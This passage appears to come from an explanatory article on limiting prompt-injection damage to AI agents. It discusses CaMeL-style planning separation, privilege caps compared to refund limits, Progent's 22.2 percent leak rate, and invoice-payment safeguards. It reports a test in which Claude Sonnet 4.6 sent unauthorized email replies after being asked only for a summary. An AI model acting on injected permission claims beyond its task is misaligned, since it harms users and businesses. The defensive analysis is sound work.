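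Separation also limits the effect of a lie. In the test where Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent unauthorized replies, the user had asked only for a summary. A CaMeL planner given that request would have written a program with no step for sending email, and no claim of permission inside an email could have added one. A genuine permission in an email couldn't have added the step either, which is the drawback Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to. They accept that separation is justified for simple uses, and many business tasks are simple in this sense.

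Limits on an agent's privileges still apply when a message misleads it. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the employer uses software to cap refunds. If the cap is $50 per order, even a convincing lie can't get a customer more than that. OpenAI recommends putting the same controls on an agent as on a human worker in the same position.

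The limits have to be precise, because Progent's restrictions still let through 22.2 percent of the attacks with false data. The company also has to accept some loss, because a lie that stays under the cap can still succeed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Businesses have never stopped people from lying to their staff, so they limit how much each employee can give away without a second check.

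If the payment tool in the invoice system accepts only accounts in the supplier records, the thief has to get the record changed. The company should therefore not let any agent that reads invoices change those records.
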